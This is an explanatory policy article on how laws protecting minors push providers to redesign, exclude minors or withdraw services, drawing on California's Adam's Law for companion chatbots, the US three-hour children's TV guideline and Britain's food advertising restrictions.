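# When Rules Protecting Minors Lead Providers to Withdraw Services for Them

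## How a duty to protect children can push a provider to leave

Laws that protect minors from harmful media usually place duties on providers, meaning the broadcasters, websites, app makers and other companies or people that offer a service. (A minor is a person under 18, unless a law sets another age.) Such a duty makes minors more expensive or riskier to serve, and a provider can respond by making the service safer for them or by no longer serving them. Lawmakers generally hope providers will make the service safer. When providers shut minors out instead, some observers consider this a failure of regulation, while others consider it the right result for a product that was never safe for minors.

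On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots, AI chatbots for a continuing personal relationship. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. A company that keeps its under-18 users must assess the risks to them before each major release, build parental controls, maintain a crisis protocol, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a minor, among other duties. If the company bars minors, it has only to establish its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, as Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law*. Both options are lawful, and the company will probably consider which costs less.

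### What a provider can do

Redesign means changing a service so that minors can keep using it with less risk. Usually the provider builds a separate version for them, which requires knowing which users are minors. A provider that would rather not find out can give the protected version to everyone. Adam's Law allows this, and so does the children's code of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Age appropriate application* tells providers either to establish age with a certainty that suits the risk or to apply the code's standards to all users. Protecting everyone does a provider little harm when adults hardly notice the protections, as with stricter privacy settings, but it could ruin a companion chatbot's business. Under the text of Adam's Law, reproduced in *SB 1119* (2026) by the legislative tracker GovBuddy, adults would start with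 limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, and the provider could lift these only once it actually knew that a user was not a child.

Exclusion means refusing minors a service or feature that adults can still use. For example, Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, closed only its open-ended chat to under-18s. To actually exclude minors, a provider needs age checks that most of them cannot get past.

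Many providers have preferred nominal exclusion, which bars minors in the terms of service without effective checks, so many minors stay by giving a false age. *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026) describes how platforms barred under-13s but relied entirely on self-reported age. A child who lied was then said to have "circumvented" the rule, which drew attention away from the platform's lack of safeguards. Real checks were rare even on services aimed at children. The British standards body BSI cites OECD research in which only two of 50 such services systematically established age when a user opened an account.

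The two remaining responses are market exit and non-compliance. Market exit means ending a service for everyone in a place or dropping a whole product line. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes a well-documented example from outside the online world, in medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants filed for bankruptcy, mass litigation shifted to DuPont, which had supplied a material. Large suppliers then withdrew from the implant market because the possible liability far exceeded the profit they made there. Non-compliance means the provider carries on as before and risks the penalties. This is most tempting for a provider with few assets to seize, or one in a country that the regulator cannot easily reach.

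### Duties about conduct and duties to supply

Whether a provider can avoid a duty by excluding minors depends on the kind of duty. A conduct duty governs how a provider must treat the minors it serves, so a provider that serves none has nothing to comply with. Adam's Law imposes this kind of duty. Its definitions limit the statute to "an operator who allows child users once age has been determined", except for the provisions on age determination, the published description of age determination, and penalties.

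A supply duty requires a provider to offer something for minors, so withdrawing it is a breach. The standard example is a television channel's obligation to broadcast children's programmes. The duty prohibits a provider from excluding minors, but a reluctant provider can still do the minimum, or give up the whole business if the duty costs more than the business earns. A supply duty also makes sense only if minors should have what is being supplied. A legislature that regards companion chatbots as dangerous to teenagers has no reason to require anyone to offer them to teenagers.

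### How a provider comes to know a user's age

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. The weakest is asking users to type their birth date. The international standard covers age verification, age estimation and age inference, according to *ISO/IEC 27566-1*, a summary by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation. Verification can use an identity document, estimation can use a face scan, and inference can use the user's behaviour.

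Adam's Law also relies on age signals from operating systems. Under a separate California statute, an operating system must ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, and must pass an age bracket to apps (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). A web browser may not provide this signal, in which case the chatbot company must meet the standard of California's 2024 social media law, for which the state's attorney general has proposed regulations. According to Eichen and Leong, the proposed regulations would allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not self-declared age or a mere restriction in the terms of service. If the final version keeps that position, a company will not satisfy the law by excluding minors in name only.

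Older law often gave providers a reason to avoid checking users' ages. Under an actual-knowledge standard, duties apply only when the provider knows that a user is a minor. The leading example is the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires parental consent before a provider collects personal data from children under 13. COPPA covers services directed to young children regardless of what the provider knows, but it covers general-audience services only when the provider has actual knowledge. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, explains that a general-audience service need not investigate its users' ages. If it asks for a birth date and a user gives one that implies an age under 13, it then has actual knowledge. An answer to "What grade are you in?" can have the same effect.

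A provider that never asks users' ages has no duty, but one that asks must obtain parental consent for a child or turn the child away, which gives providers a reason not to ask. The FTC has tried to make checking less risky with a policy statement promising not to bring COPPA cases against eligible providers that collect data without a parent's consent to determine age. However, a general-audience service that learns a user is a child still comes under the act. Adam's Law removes the advantage of not knowing. It requires a company to determine ages or protect everyone, and an app developer that receives the age signal legally has actual knowledge of the user's age range.

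### A model of the decision

A little algebra shows how these factors interact. Let R be the provider's yearly net revenue from minors before the rule, and C the yearly cost of the safer version. After the redesign, the provider still faces expected penalties of pL, where p is the probability of having to pay and L is the amount. If the provider excludes minors instead, some will stay by giving a false age. Let k be the share of R that the provider keeps through them, and S the expected penalties for serving them.

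Redesign then brings in R − C − pL, and exclusion brings in kR − S. If both routes need the same age checks, the cost of checking cancels out. Redesign pays better when

(1 − k)R + S > C + pL

The left side is the provider's cost of excluding minors, which is the revenue lost when they leave plus the penalties for those who stay. The right side is the cost of keeping minors on the service. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

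| Situation | R | C | pL | k | S | (1 − k)R + S | C + pL | Pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate penalties, real checks | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 11 | 7 | Redesign |
| Heavy penalties, real checks | 10 | 4 | 12 | 0.1 | 2 | 11 | 16 | Exclusion |
| Moderate penalties, weak checks | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Nominal exclusion |

With moderate penalties and real checks, the provider earns 3 by redesigning the chatbot and loses 1 by excluding minors. If the penalties that remain after redesign (pL) rise from 3 to 12, and the chatbot and the cost of improving it stay the same, the provider loses 6 by redesigning. Excluding minors is the better choice once pL exceeds 7.

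With weak checks, the provider keeps four-fifths of its revenue from minors, spends nothing on their safety and is left with 8. This comparison makes redesign look better than it is, because a typed birth date costs almost nothing, while a separate version for minors may need proper age assurance. To make redesign the better choice for the provider, a regulator would have to raise S from zero to more than 5 at this level of evasion, or require checks that lower k.

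Adam's Law affects each of these quantities. Penalties run up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can also sue. A company that bars minors but neglects to determine users' ages faces the same civil penalties, so S is not negligible. As for C, the American Innovators Network, an industry group, objected that the bill's costs would fall disproportionately on startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That is plausible, because a risk assessment costs about the same whether a chatbot has a thousand minors or a million, while R grows with their number. A small provider therefore has more reason than a large one to exclude minors. The legislature partly addressed this objection by exempting companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from the law's independent audits until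 2032.

### Why the wording of a duty matters

The size of pL depends heavily on whether a provider can escape liability by being careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, separates the choice of how much care to take from the choice of how much of an activity to engage in. If x is spending on care and p(x)h is the expected harm that remains, each round of the activity costs an injurer x + p(x)h under strict liability, because it pays for every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays for accidents only if its care fell below the standard set by the courts, so an injurer that meets the standard bears only x. If the courts set the standard correctly, both rules lead to the same level of care, but injurers engage in less of the activity under strict liability because each round costs them more.

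Suppose a careful redesign of the invented chatbot still leaves harm worth 12 a year. Under an absolute duty to prevent harm, pL is 12 and the provider does better by excluding minors, as in the table. Under a duty to take reasonable measures, a provider that has taken them owes nothing, so pL is zero and redesign is the better option, by 11 to 4. Adam's Law mostly takes the second form, requiring "reasonable measures" against a list of harmful chatbot behaviours, though a provider unsure what a court will find reasonable still faces some risk of liability.

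This does not make the milder duty better. In Shavell's model, strict liability leads to the right amount of activity and negligence leads to too much, because an injurer who takes due care ignores the harm that remains. By that reasoning, a company that does 12 of harm to earn 10 should stop, and a law that makes it leave is working properly. But this result holds only if damages equal the harm, and a fine set well above the harm would drive out services worth having. Shavell also assumes that injurer and victim are strangers, whereas minors are the provider's users. Some may benefit from a chatbot by far more than the provider earns from them, and R does not include that extra benefit.

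Research on product liability gives some support to the idea of a turning point. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* that among US manufacturers, low to moderate expected liability costs were associated with more product innovation and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability raised the intensity of research and development by 15 percent. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sued firms were about 40 percent less likely to apply to introduce a new device in the affected category while lawsuits were active, a period that averaged about seven years. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the devices that firms introduced during and after it were safer than earlier ones. The parallel with online services is loose because a website can turn away one age group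 and keep its other customers, which a maker of hip implants can hardly do.

### What the model leaves out

Concern for its reputation can lead a company to keep minors and improve the product to earn parents' trust, or to drop them after one terrible news story. A 15-year-old user may be a paying adult in three years, so R for a single year understates what the provider gives up. Some providers will have convictions about whether minors should use their product at all, regardless of the finances. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit may use a design change as evidence that the original design was defective. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers therefore advise firms to think carefully before redesigning in the middle of a case.

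The most serious omission is that a rule can itself reduce R, the revenue from the safer version. Adam's Law switches off push notifications to minors by default, limits their hours, and forbids advertising that draws on personal information from their chats. Suppose such limits halve R in the first row of the table, from 10 to 5. The provider then loses 2 by redesigning but still only 1 by excluding minors, because the few who slip through use the unrestricted adult version. Exclusion is now the better option for the provider, even though penalties have not increased.

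All of this concerns the provider's interest, but a rule protecting minors must be judged on more than that. Evaluating such a rule requires finding out what the provider did, whether the service for minors improved, and where minors went if they lost it. The last is usually the hardest to establish. Excluded users may move to another service that meets the same want, which is called substitution. The new service may be safer or worse, and the provider that excluded them seldom has any record of the move.

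## American television: the duty to broadcast educational programmes

The Children's Television Act of 1990 imposes a conduct duty and a supply duty. The conduct duty limits advertising during children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, for both broadcasters and cable operators. On its own, this limit would give a station a reason to show fewer children's programmes, because each hour of them would earn less. The supply duty applies only to broadcasters. The Act requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, to consider at each licence renewal how far a station has served children's educational needs, including through programmes designed for that purpose. A station that neglected children could in principle lose the licence it needs to broadcast.

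The FCC's first rules, in 1991, required stations to document their efforts but set no minimum amount of programming, as Walsh (1991) reported in *Education Week*. Some stations took advantage of this. Jordan (2000) reports in *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?* that researchers who examined stations' claims in the early 1990s found *The Jetsons*, *Power Rangers* and *Biker Mice from Mars* listed as educational. Stations also aired many educational programmes before children were likely to be awake.

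### The three-hour guideline

In August 1996 the FCC adopted a more precise standard, arguing that the market discouraged educational programmes (FCC, 1996). According to a summary in IRIS, a European legal newsletter, children's audiences are small, an educational programme usually suits only part of that audience, and the advertising limits reduce revenue further. The FCC thus counted the Act's own advertising limits among the reasons why stations would not supply enough educational programmes unless required to.

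Under the new definition, educating children aged 16 and under had to be a significant purpose of a "core" programme. The programme had to last at least half an hour, air weekly between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and be labelled as educational. The lesson could be academic, social or emotional, so many sitcoms could qualify.

Three hours a week was a guideline, not an absolute minimum. If a station averaged three hours of core programmes, FCC staff could approve the children's part of its renewal application. They could also approve a station with somewhat less if its specials, short programmes and public service announcements showed an equal commitment. Any other station had to persuade the full Commission. Most stations seem to have preferred to meet the three-hour guideline. The FCC reviewed the reports of 130 commercial stations for 1997 to 1999 and concluded that broadcasters were complying,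 according to HispanicAd's *FCC Study* (2000).

How much the rule changed is disputed. The Cato Institute's *Regulation in Newspeak* objected that most stations already aired three qualifying hours, and that the rule forced them to transmit speech the government approved of. Even Quello (1996), a commissioner who voted for the order, feared that it would set a precedent for "future First Amendment incursions". Schmitt (1999), in *The Three-Hour Rule*, partly supports Cato on the number of hours, finding that the amount of educational programming in Philadelphia had stayed roughly the same since January 1997, eight months before the guideline took effect. However, the schedule had improved because programmes had moved out of the hours before dawn. Stations had also known about the guideline for five months by January 1997, so some may already have added programmes to prepare for it.

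### What researchers found in the programmes

The best evidence on quality comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, where Schmitt and Jordan worked. Each year its coders watched three episodes of every core programme they could identify on Philadelphia's commercial stations. They gave each episode up to four points for a lesson that was clear, central to the programme, suited to its intended audience and applicable to children's lives, and up to four more for overall quality. Episodes scoring about 6.7 or more out of eight counted as highly educational, and those scoring about 3.3 or less as minimally educational.

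Children Now, an advocacy group, published a national study of children's educational television in 2008. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says* describes the method. The researchers chose the 30 educational programmes that commercial stations aired most widely across 24 markets and picked three episodes of each at random. Coders gave each episode zero, one or two points on each of six criteria. A total of 11 or 12 counted as highly educational, and six or less as minimally educational. RBR's *Study lambastes commercial kidvid* gives the share of episodes that scored in between.

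| Season | Study | Programmes | Highly educational | Moderately | Minimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998/99 | Schmitt, Philadelphia | 44 | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 1999/2000 | Jordan, Philadelphia | 41 | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| 2007/08 | Children Now, national | 30 | 13% | 63% | 23% |

Youth Today reported Children Now's conclusion that the share of episodes rated highly educational had fallen by more than half in a decade. Part of that fall probably comes from a stricter cut-off, since an episode needed 92 percent of the available points to reach the top category in 2008 but only 83 percent in the Annenberg studies. The share also fell between the two Annenberg seasons, partly because *The Magic School Bus*, one of the best programmes, returned to Philadelphia too late in the season for Jordan's sample. The share rated minimally educational hardly changed, even though Children Now set a stricter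 cut-off for that category too.

These percentages are shares of the episodes sampled. Because stations repeated the better programmes more often, Jordan estimated that only 11 percent of the educational programmes broadcast in a typical week had little educational content. However, the sample may have overstated the programmes' quality, because producers and networks supplied most of the Annenberg tapes and could have sent their best episodes. Schmitt compared these tapes with episodes recorded at random and found little difference overall, although syndicated programmes (those that producers sell station by station) scored lower when the researchers had recorded them off the air.

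None of these studies tested what children learned. Jordan later acknowledged in On Wisconsin's *What Is Educational Television?* that researchers did not know what children learned from the social lessons that dominated network programmes.

### Meeting the duty at the lowest cost

Many local stations had worried about the expense of making or buying new programmes. In 1997 the main networks agreed to supply most or all of the three hours, so affiliated stations across the country could meet the guideline with the same programmes. Local production suffered, and Schmitt found that 24 of the 89 locally made educational programmes in stations' recent reports no longer aired as core programming. Independent stations bought syndicated shows instead, and two stations in the same city sometimes ran the same one.

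Most stations broadcast only the minimum three hours of educational programmes a week. The ten stations in Philadelphia averaged 3.4 hours in 1999/2000, and 59 percent of stations in Children Now's national sample offered only the minimum. Stations also kept these programmes out of valuable airtime. Jordan found none in prime time and only 7 percent on weekday afternoons, when many children were watching. In 26 weeks, the CBS station in Philadelphia moved its two midday Saturday programmes 16 times because it was under contract to show sport. It gave one of them a replacement slot at 5 a.m., which did not count towards the three hours.

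Broadcasters could also reduce the cost of the educational duty by showing programmes for teenagers. The duty covers children up to 16, but the FCC applies the advertising limits only to programmes made for children of 12 and under. A programme for 13- to 16-year-olds could therefore count towards the three hours without any limit on its advertising. In the Annenberg samples, the share of programmes made for teenagers rose from 23 percent in 1998 to 36 percent in 2000, while the share for preschoolers fell from 14 to 7 percent. The advertising rules may not have been the main reason for this shift, as some advertisers did not regard preschoolers as a legitimate market anyway. NBC filled its whole Saturday block with teenage shows, including *NBA Inside Stuff*, a basketball programme that Jordan rated among the lowest. In 2000, shows for teenagers were significantly more likely than the others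 to be minimally educational.

Saturday-morning cartoons gradually disappeared from the networks as well. NBC replaced its cartoons with teenage comedies in 1992. ABC, CBS and The CW later turned to Litton Entertainment, an outside producer that sold them blocks of live-action shows about animals, travel and science. The CW's switch in 2014 ended the last Saturday cartoon block on the main English-language networks. The guideline may have hastened this, since a network willing to give children only three hours a week had no time left for plain entertainment, but it cannot have caused NBC's decision, which came four years before it.

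### The Univision penalty

The main enforcement case concerned Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster that had made little effort to comply. It had listed telenovelas (serial dramas) as its educational programmes for children. In August 2005 a church group, the Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ, opposed the licence renewal of Univision's Cleveland station, arguing that one of these serials, *Cómplices al Rescate*, was a general-audience show without a significant educational purpose. A Latino media coalition made a similar complaint about the San Francisco station the following year.

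FCC staff then reviewed the reports of all Univision's stations. The FCC's *In the Matter of Shareholders of Univision Communications Inc* (2007) identified 24 stations that may have fallen short by 309 hours each over 116 weeks. Univision settled for $24 million, or about $3,200 for each missing hour, and accepted a compliance plan. Commissioner Michael Copps called it the largest fine in the FCC's history, according to Next TV's *FCC Approves Univision Sale*.

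Univision had an unusually strong reason to settle. Its owners were selling the company for about $13.7 billion and needed the FCC's consent to transfer the licences, and the FCC generally withholds consent while complaints are pending. The case also depended on outside complaints. Univision's stations had openly named the telenovelas in their quarterly reports since 2004, but the FCC examined those reports only after the two groups complained.

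The FCC would find it much harder to act against a real children's programme with a feeble lesson. In the same order, it rejected a separate complaint about Univision's programming because federal law and the First Amendment give broadcasters wide discretion over what they show. A regulator can count hours without interfering with that discretion, but it must judge content to say that a cartoon about friendship teaches too little.

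### Cable, streaming and the shrinking audience

Broadcasters would probably have lost interest in children even without the guideline. Broadcast television's share of viewing fell from 77 percent in 1990 to 41 percent in 2009, according to Kidscreen's *FCC reopens kids TV legislation* (2009). Cable channels such as Nickelodeon offered children's programmes all day, and streaming services later offered them on demand. Once children had these alternatives, a few hours on Saturday morning were much less valuable to a network.

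The advertising limits alone explain less of the withdrawal. Cable operators were under the same limits, and children's channels still flourished on cable. The comparison is imperfect because cable channels also collect subscription fees and can better afford to lose some advertising. The same limit would do more harm to a broadcaster funded only by advertising, especially once its young audience had shrunk.

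By the 2017/18 season, few children were watching the required programmes. According to NBC and CBS figures that the broadcasters' trade association gave the FCC, 95 percent of the audience for these programmes was over 18, and about two-thirds was over 55. On average, fewer than 90 children per station watched a given programme through an antenna. The FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* (2019) treated this as a natural result of the many alternatives children had.

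The programmes themselves may be partly to blame. After public television launched a 24-hour children's channel, children's viewing of public television rose by 47 percent in low-income families and by 32 percent in homes with only broadcast television. These figures come from public television, which had an interest in presenting its work favourably, but they suggest that many children would still watch a free channel that was really made for them.

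### The relaxation of 2019

In July 2019 the FCC's Republican majority loosened the rules. Stations must still air 156 hours of core programmes a year, an average of three a week, but only 26 hours a quarter must be regular weekly programmes, according to the FCC's *Children's Educational Television*. The remaining third can be specials and other irregular or short programmes. A station may move up to 13 hours a quarter from its main channel to a secondary digital one, and core programmes may now air from 6 a.m. The FCC also abolished the duty to air three more hours a week for each secondary channel that a station ran around the clock, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Most FCC KidVid Rule Changes Become Effective on September 16, 2019* (2019).

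The FCC argued that children had more educational programmes to choose from than ever, on cable, online and on free television, and that broadcasters needed more flexibility and fewer burdens. It acknowledged that children in minority and low-income households were more likely to depend on an antenna. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel dissented largely on their behalf. She did not think the rules should be cut back just because many families could watch children's programmes on demand, according to Common Dreams' *Weakening TV Programming Rules, GOP-Controlled FCC Throws Kids Under Bus* (2019). Her colleague Geoffrey Starks objected that deaf children could lose out because the FCC does not require captions on short programmes or secondary channels, according to TV Technology's *FCC Changes Kidvid Rules, Giving Broadcasters Greater Flexibility*.

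In defending the change, Commissioner Brendan Carr had cited Ion as an example of the abundance on free television. The network's secondary channel, Qubo, carried 111 hours of educational programmes a week, and Ion had told the FCC that it would remain committed to children whatever the outcome. E. W. Scripps bought Ion in January 2021 and closed Qubo the following month. The old rules would have required the new owner to keep some programmes for children on its secondary channels, but only a fraction of Qubo's schedule, since by Ion's account the channel aired almost six times the required amount.

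The FCC has continued to enforce the advertising limits. Univision later paid $300,000 to settle an investigation into excess advertising and links to websites in children's programmes, and the FCC renewed the licences of 41 Univision stations, according to TV Technology's *Univision Pays $300,000 to Settle FCC Investigation into Kidvid Violations*.

### Why a station accepts such a duty and a website need not

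Broadcasters could not lawfully stop serving children, so they kept airing the required three hours a week even when they had little commercial interest in that audience. The quality of those programmes depended on the FCC's loose definition of "educational" and on whether anyone complained. Owners had no good reason to give up a station to avoid the duty, because the licence was worth far more than compliance cost and three hours is less than 2 percent of a week.

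Congress could also present the duty as a fair exchange. The FCC's *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995) restated the principle that broadcasters owe the public a service in return for free and exclusive use of the airwaves. Frequencies are scarce, so each licence prevents someone else from broadcasting. The programming duty never extended to cable channels.

A website, streaming service or chatbot company in the United States needs no comparable licence, and no federal law obliges it to offer anything to minors. Such a law would face a serious constitutional challenge. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court held that the scarcity argument for regulating broadcasters does not apply to the internet. After the 2019 vote Jeff Chester, a veteran of the campaign for the original rules, called on Congress in *FCC Commissioners Channel Scrooge and Weaken Children's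 TV Safeguards* to require television stations, cable systems and streaming services to offer free, high-quality children's programmes. This duty would extend to companies that do not hold the scarce licences that had justified the old one. The European Union imposes such a duty on streaming services for a different purpose, requiring them to reserve at least 30 percent of their catalogues for European works.

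## British television: advertising limits and the end of programme quotas

In Britain, Parliament loosened the duty to show children's programmes a few years before the regulator restricted advertising around them. When the restrictions came, a commercial channel that earned less from children's programmes was free to show fewer of them. American broadcasters faced advertising limits and a duty to air educational programmes at the same time.

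The Broadcasting Act 1990 required ITV, the oldest commercial channel, to broadcast a suitable proportion of children's programmes. The Communications Act 2003 ended specific requirements of this kind for the commercial public service channels (ITV1, its breakfast service GMTV, Channel 4 and Five), according to *The future of children's television programming* (2007), published by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. A channel planning a significant change now had to consult Ofcom and take account of its opinion, but could make the final decision itself. Ofcom still had to consider whether the public service channels together offered a suitable quantity and range of children's programmes. The publicly funded BBC counted towards that total, so no single commercial channel was responsible for it.

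### The restrictions on food advertising

In December 2003, amid concern about childhood obesity, the government asked Ofcom to consider stricter rules on advertising food to children. Ofcom's *Television Advertising of Food and Drink Products to Children* (2007) set out the final rules, which apply to food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar. From 1 April 2007, most channels could not advertise these products in or around programmes made for children or likely to appeal particularly to those aged 4 to 9. On 1 January 2008, the ban extended to programmes of particular appeal to children aged 4 to 15. Children's channels had until 1 January 2009 to remove the advertisements entirely.

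Whether the ban applies depends on the programme. A channel showing a cartoon at 4 p.m. cannot sell the advertising break to a maker of sugary cereal, but it can if it replaces the cartoon with a quiz show for adults. In the earlier model, the rule reduced R, the revenue from serving children, and the channel no longer faced a penalty for dropping them. In its 2006 consultation, Ofcom recognised that lost revenue might make children's programmes less attractive to schedule, but it also thought that channels would want to establish themselves with young viewers.

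Ofcom expected the main commercial channels to have direct losses of only about 0.3 percent of their revenue. It forecast an average loss of 4.7 percent for children's channels, and more than 15 percent for one of them. These channels had no adult programmes to move the advertisements to.

### What the commercial channels did

ITV1 showed about eight hours of children's programmes a week in 2005. In 2006 ITV proposed a large cut, but settled on a smaller one after Ofcom objected. ITV also launched CITV, a free digital channel for children, and moved some of its programmes there, but CITV had no public service obligations. In 2007 Five dropped its strand for older children and concentrated on younger ones. Channel 4 had already stopped commissioning programmes specifically for children.

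The figures below come from Ofcom's 2007 review and all predate the advertising ban. The spending figures are in 2006 prices and are calculated from the totals and percentages Ofcom published.

| Measure | Earlier | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children's programmes on ITV1 | 724 hours (2004) | 468 hours | −35% |
| New UK children's programmes on ITV1 | 362 hours (1998) | 146 hours | −60% |
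| New UK children's programmes on Five | 353 hours (1998) | 150 hours | −58% |
| Commercial public service channels' spending on new UK children's programmes | about £66 million (1998) | about £36 million | −46% |

The decline continued after the ban began. In March 2008 ITV went ahead with a 36 percent cut in children's output. Marketing Week's *Ofcom admits it is powerless over kids' programming* (2008) reported that ITV blamed poor ratings and revenue from children's programmes, the food advertising restrictions and its falling overall revenue. Ofcom had asked for more hours, but concluded that ITV had met its legal obligations by taking that opinion into account and that the regulator was "unable to take any further action".

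Later in 2008, Ofcom reported that commercial channels' investment in new children's programmes had fallen by more than 80 percent in ten years. By 2014, ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 (the former Five) together spent only £3 million a year on such programmes, 74 percent less than in 2008, according to World Screen's *Ofcom*. The BBC accounted for nearly 97 percent of public service spending on new UK children's programmes.

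The total supply of children's programmes in Britain still grew, from about 20,000 hours a year in 1998 to more than 112,000 in 2006, mostly because of new cable and satellite channels. However, cartoons made up two-thirds of the commercial children's channels' output, and these channels provided only about a tenth of investment in new UK programmes.

Ofcom thought the future of new UK children's drama and factual programmes was especially uncertain outside the BBC. A broadcaster typically pays about a quarter of the budget of a pre-school programme, because the producer can also earn money from toys and foreign sales, but it has to pay almost the whole cost of a drama or factual programme. In Ofcom's survey, 80 percent of parents of pre-school children were satisfied with what the public service channels provided, compared with 68 percent of parents of young teenagers.

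### How much the advertising ban explains

The commercial channels' spending had fallen by nearly half before the ban began. While the ban was still new, Claire Beale wrote in the *Independent* (*Claire Beale on Advertising*) that the decline had begun long before, though the shrewdest food advertisers had seen restrictions coming. The government had first asked for tighter rules in 2003, and food advertising in children's airtime had gradually decreased since then, so some of the earlier decline may have been a response to the expected ban.

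Competition was probably a larger cause. As channels multiplied, each had a smaller audience to offer advertisers, and the revenue children's broadcasters earned from advertising and subscriptions fell after 2001. The main commercial channels in other countries also cut children's programmes. In Germany they showed 46 percent fewer hours in 2006 than in 2001, and in France the cut was 22 percent by 2005. France's quotas for children's programmes may have slowed the decline there, but far fewer French homes had multichannel television.

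ITV also had a strong financial reason to replace its children's programmes even without the ban. Ofcom estimated that ITV1 gave up £18 million to £28 million a year by showing them in its late-afternoon slot instead of something else. It expected the ban to cost all the main commercial channels together only £3.8 million to £6.5 million a year in children's airtime.

From 1998 to 2004, ITV1 showed between 708 and 764 hours of children's programmes a year, even as competition grew from six dedicated children's channels to 20. Over the next two years it cut those hours by more than a third, although only three more children's channels had appeared. This timing suggests that the old obligation had kept ITV from making a cut it already had commercial reasons to make. The timing is not conclusive, because ITV's revenue was also falling in those years.

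The ban may still have hastened the final stage. The 2014 figures imply that commercial channels spent about £12 million on new UK children's programmes in 2008, down from about £36 million in 2006. The two amounts come from different Ofcom series and may use different price levels, but the fall was clearly steep and coincided with the first stages of the ban. It also followed ITV's 2006 decision to cut its output, so the timing alone does not show how much each contributed.

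Ofcom's *Changes in the nature and balance of television food advertising to children* (2008) concluded that the restrictions were not the most significant factor affecting broadcasters. Between 2005 and 2007, the main commercial channels' food advertising revenue fell by 6 percent, less than the 11 percent fall in their total advertising revenue. Children's channels lost 26 percent of their food advertising revenue, but their total advertising revenue grew by 35 percent, partly because new channels had opened.

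Revenue figures may not reflect investments that companies decided against. One company with several children's channels told Ofcom that the restrictions had left no business case for making more original programmes, so it would continue to rely mostly on imports. Other broadcasters said the rules would discourage them from starting a service for children. These companies had an interest in blaming regulation, and Ofcom thought the economic climate might also have influenced the first company's decision.

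### What the ban achieved

Ofcom predicted that children aged 4 to 15 would see 41 percent less advertising for unhealthy food than in 2005. By 2009 they were seeing 37 percent less, according to The Drum's *Ofcom 'satisfied' with current HFSS advertising restrictions* (2010). Children under 10 saw 52 percent less, slightly better than the forecast, but those aged 10 to 15 saw only 22 percent less.

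Older children watch more adult television, and the ban covers an adult programme only if children's share of its audience is at least 20 percent higher than their share of the population. If children are 15 percent of the population, the ban covers a cartoon with 100,000 viewers, half of them children, but not a family talent show with 10 million viewers, 1.5 million of them children. The talent show has 30 times as many child viewers as the cartoon.

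Advertisers made use of this. In 2007/08 children saw 63 percent less advertising for unhealthy food during children's airtime than in 2005, but 7 percent more during adult programmes on digital commercial channels. Ofcom lacked detailed data for 2005, so it used different methods to estimate exposure in the two periods. When it applied the cruder 2005 method to both, the estimated overall reduction was 18 percent instead of 34 percent.

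An independent study, *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children* (Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2012), was less favourable. It compared every advertisement available in one English region during a week in October 2006 and a week in July 2009. Channels complied almost perfectly, with only one broadcast breaking the rules among the restricted advertisements that the researchers could identify precisely. Yet unhealthy food made up 6.1 percent of the advertising time children watched in the first week and 7.0 percent in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

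The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Ofcom estimated how many advertisements children saw, while Adams and colleagues measured unhealthy food's share of all the advertising children watched. Ofcom compared against 2005, so its estimate also included reductions that advertisers had made before the ban. The two weeks in the study came from different seasons, and a few large campaigns could have affected either one. Neither Ofcom nor the study measured whether children ate better as a result.

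The UK government later decided to ban television advertising of unhealthy food before 9 p.m. and restrict paid advertising of it online. It planned to introduce these rules at the end of 2022 but postponed them to January 2026. In November 2006 Ofcom had rejected a ban before 9 p.m., partly to avoid intrusive rules for adult airtime. However, such a ban helps children's programmes by removing an advertising incentive to replace them. A channel that replaces an afternoon cartoon with an adult quiz show still cannot sell the break to a maker of sugary cereal.

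### Attempts to bring the programmes back

The Digital Economy Act 2017 partly reversed the 2003 change. It allowed Ofcom to publish criteria for providing children's programmes and, if appropriate, to set conditions such as quotas for ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5, according to Ofcom's *Children's content review* (2017). Ofcom had lacked this power when ITV cut its children's output in 2008.

Ofcom used its power to impose quotas as a threat. Its *Children's content review* (2019) reported that there were too few original programmes for older children, too few that helped children understand the world, and too few that showed them lives like their own, and that Ofcom had asked the three broadcasters for plans. C21Media's *Ofcom welcomes PSBs kids plans* reported that Ofcom called the plans "a positive and significant step" and said it would monitor them. Ofcom did not impose quotas, so the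 broadcasters could still decide how much to supply, but they now had to consider what Ofcom might do if they supplied too little.

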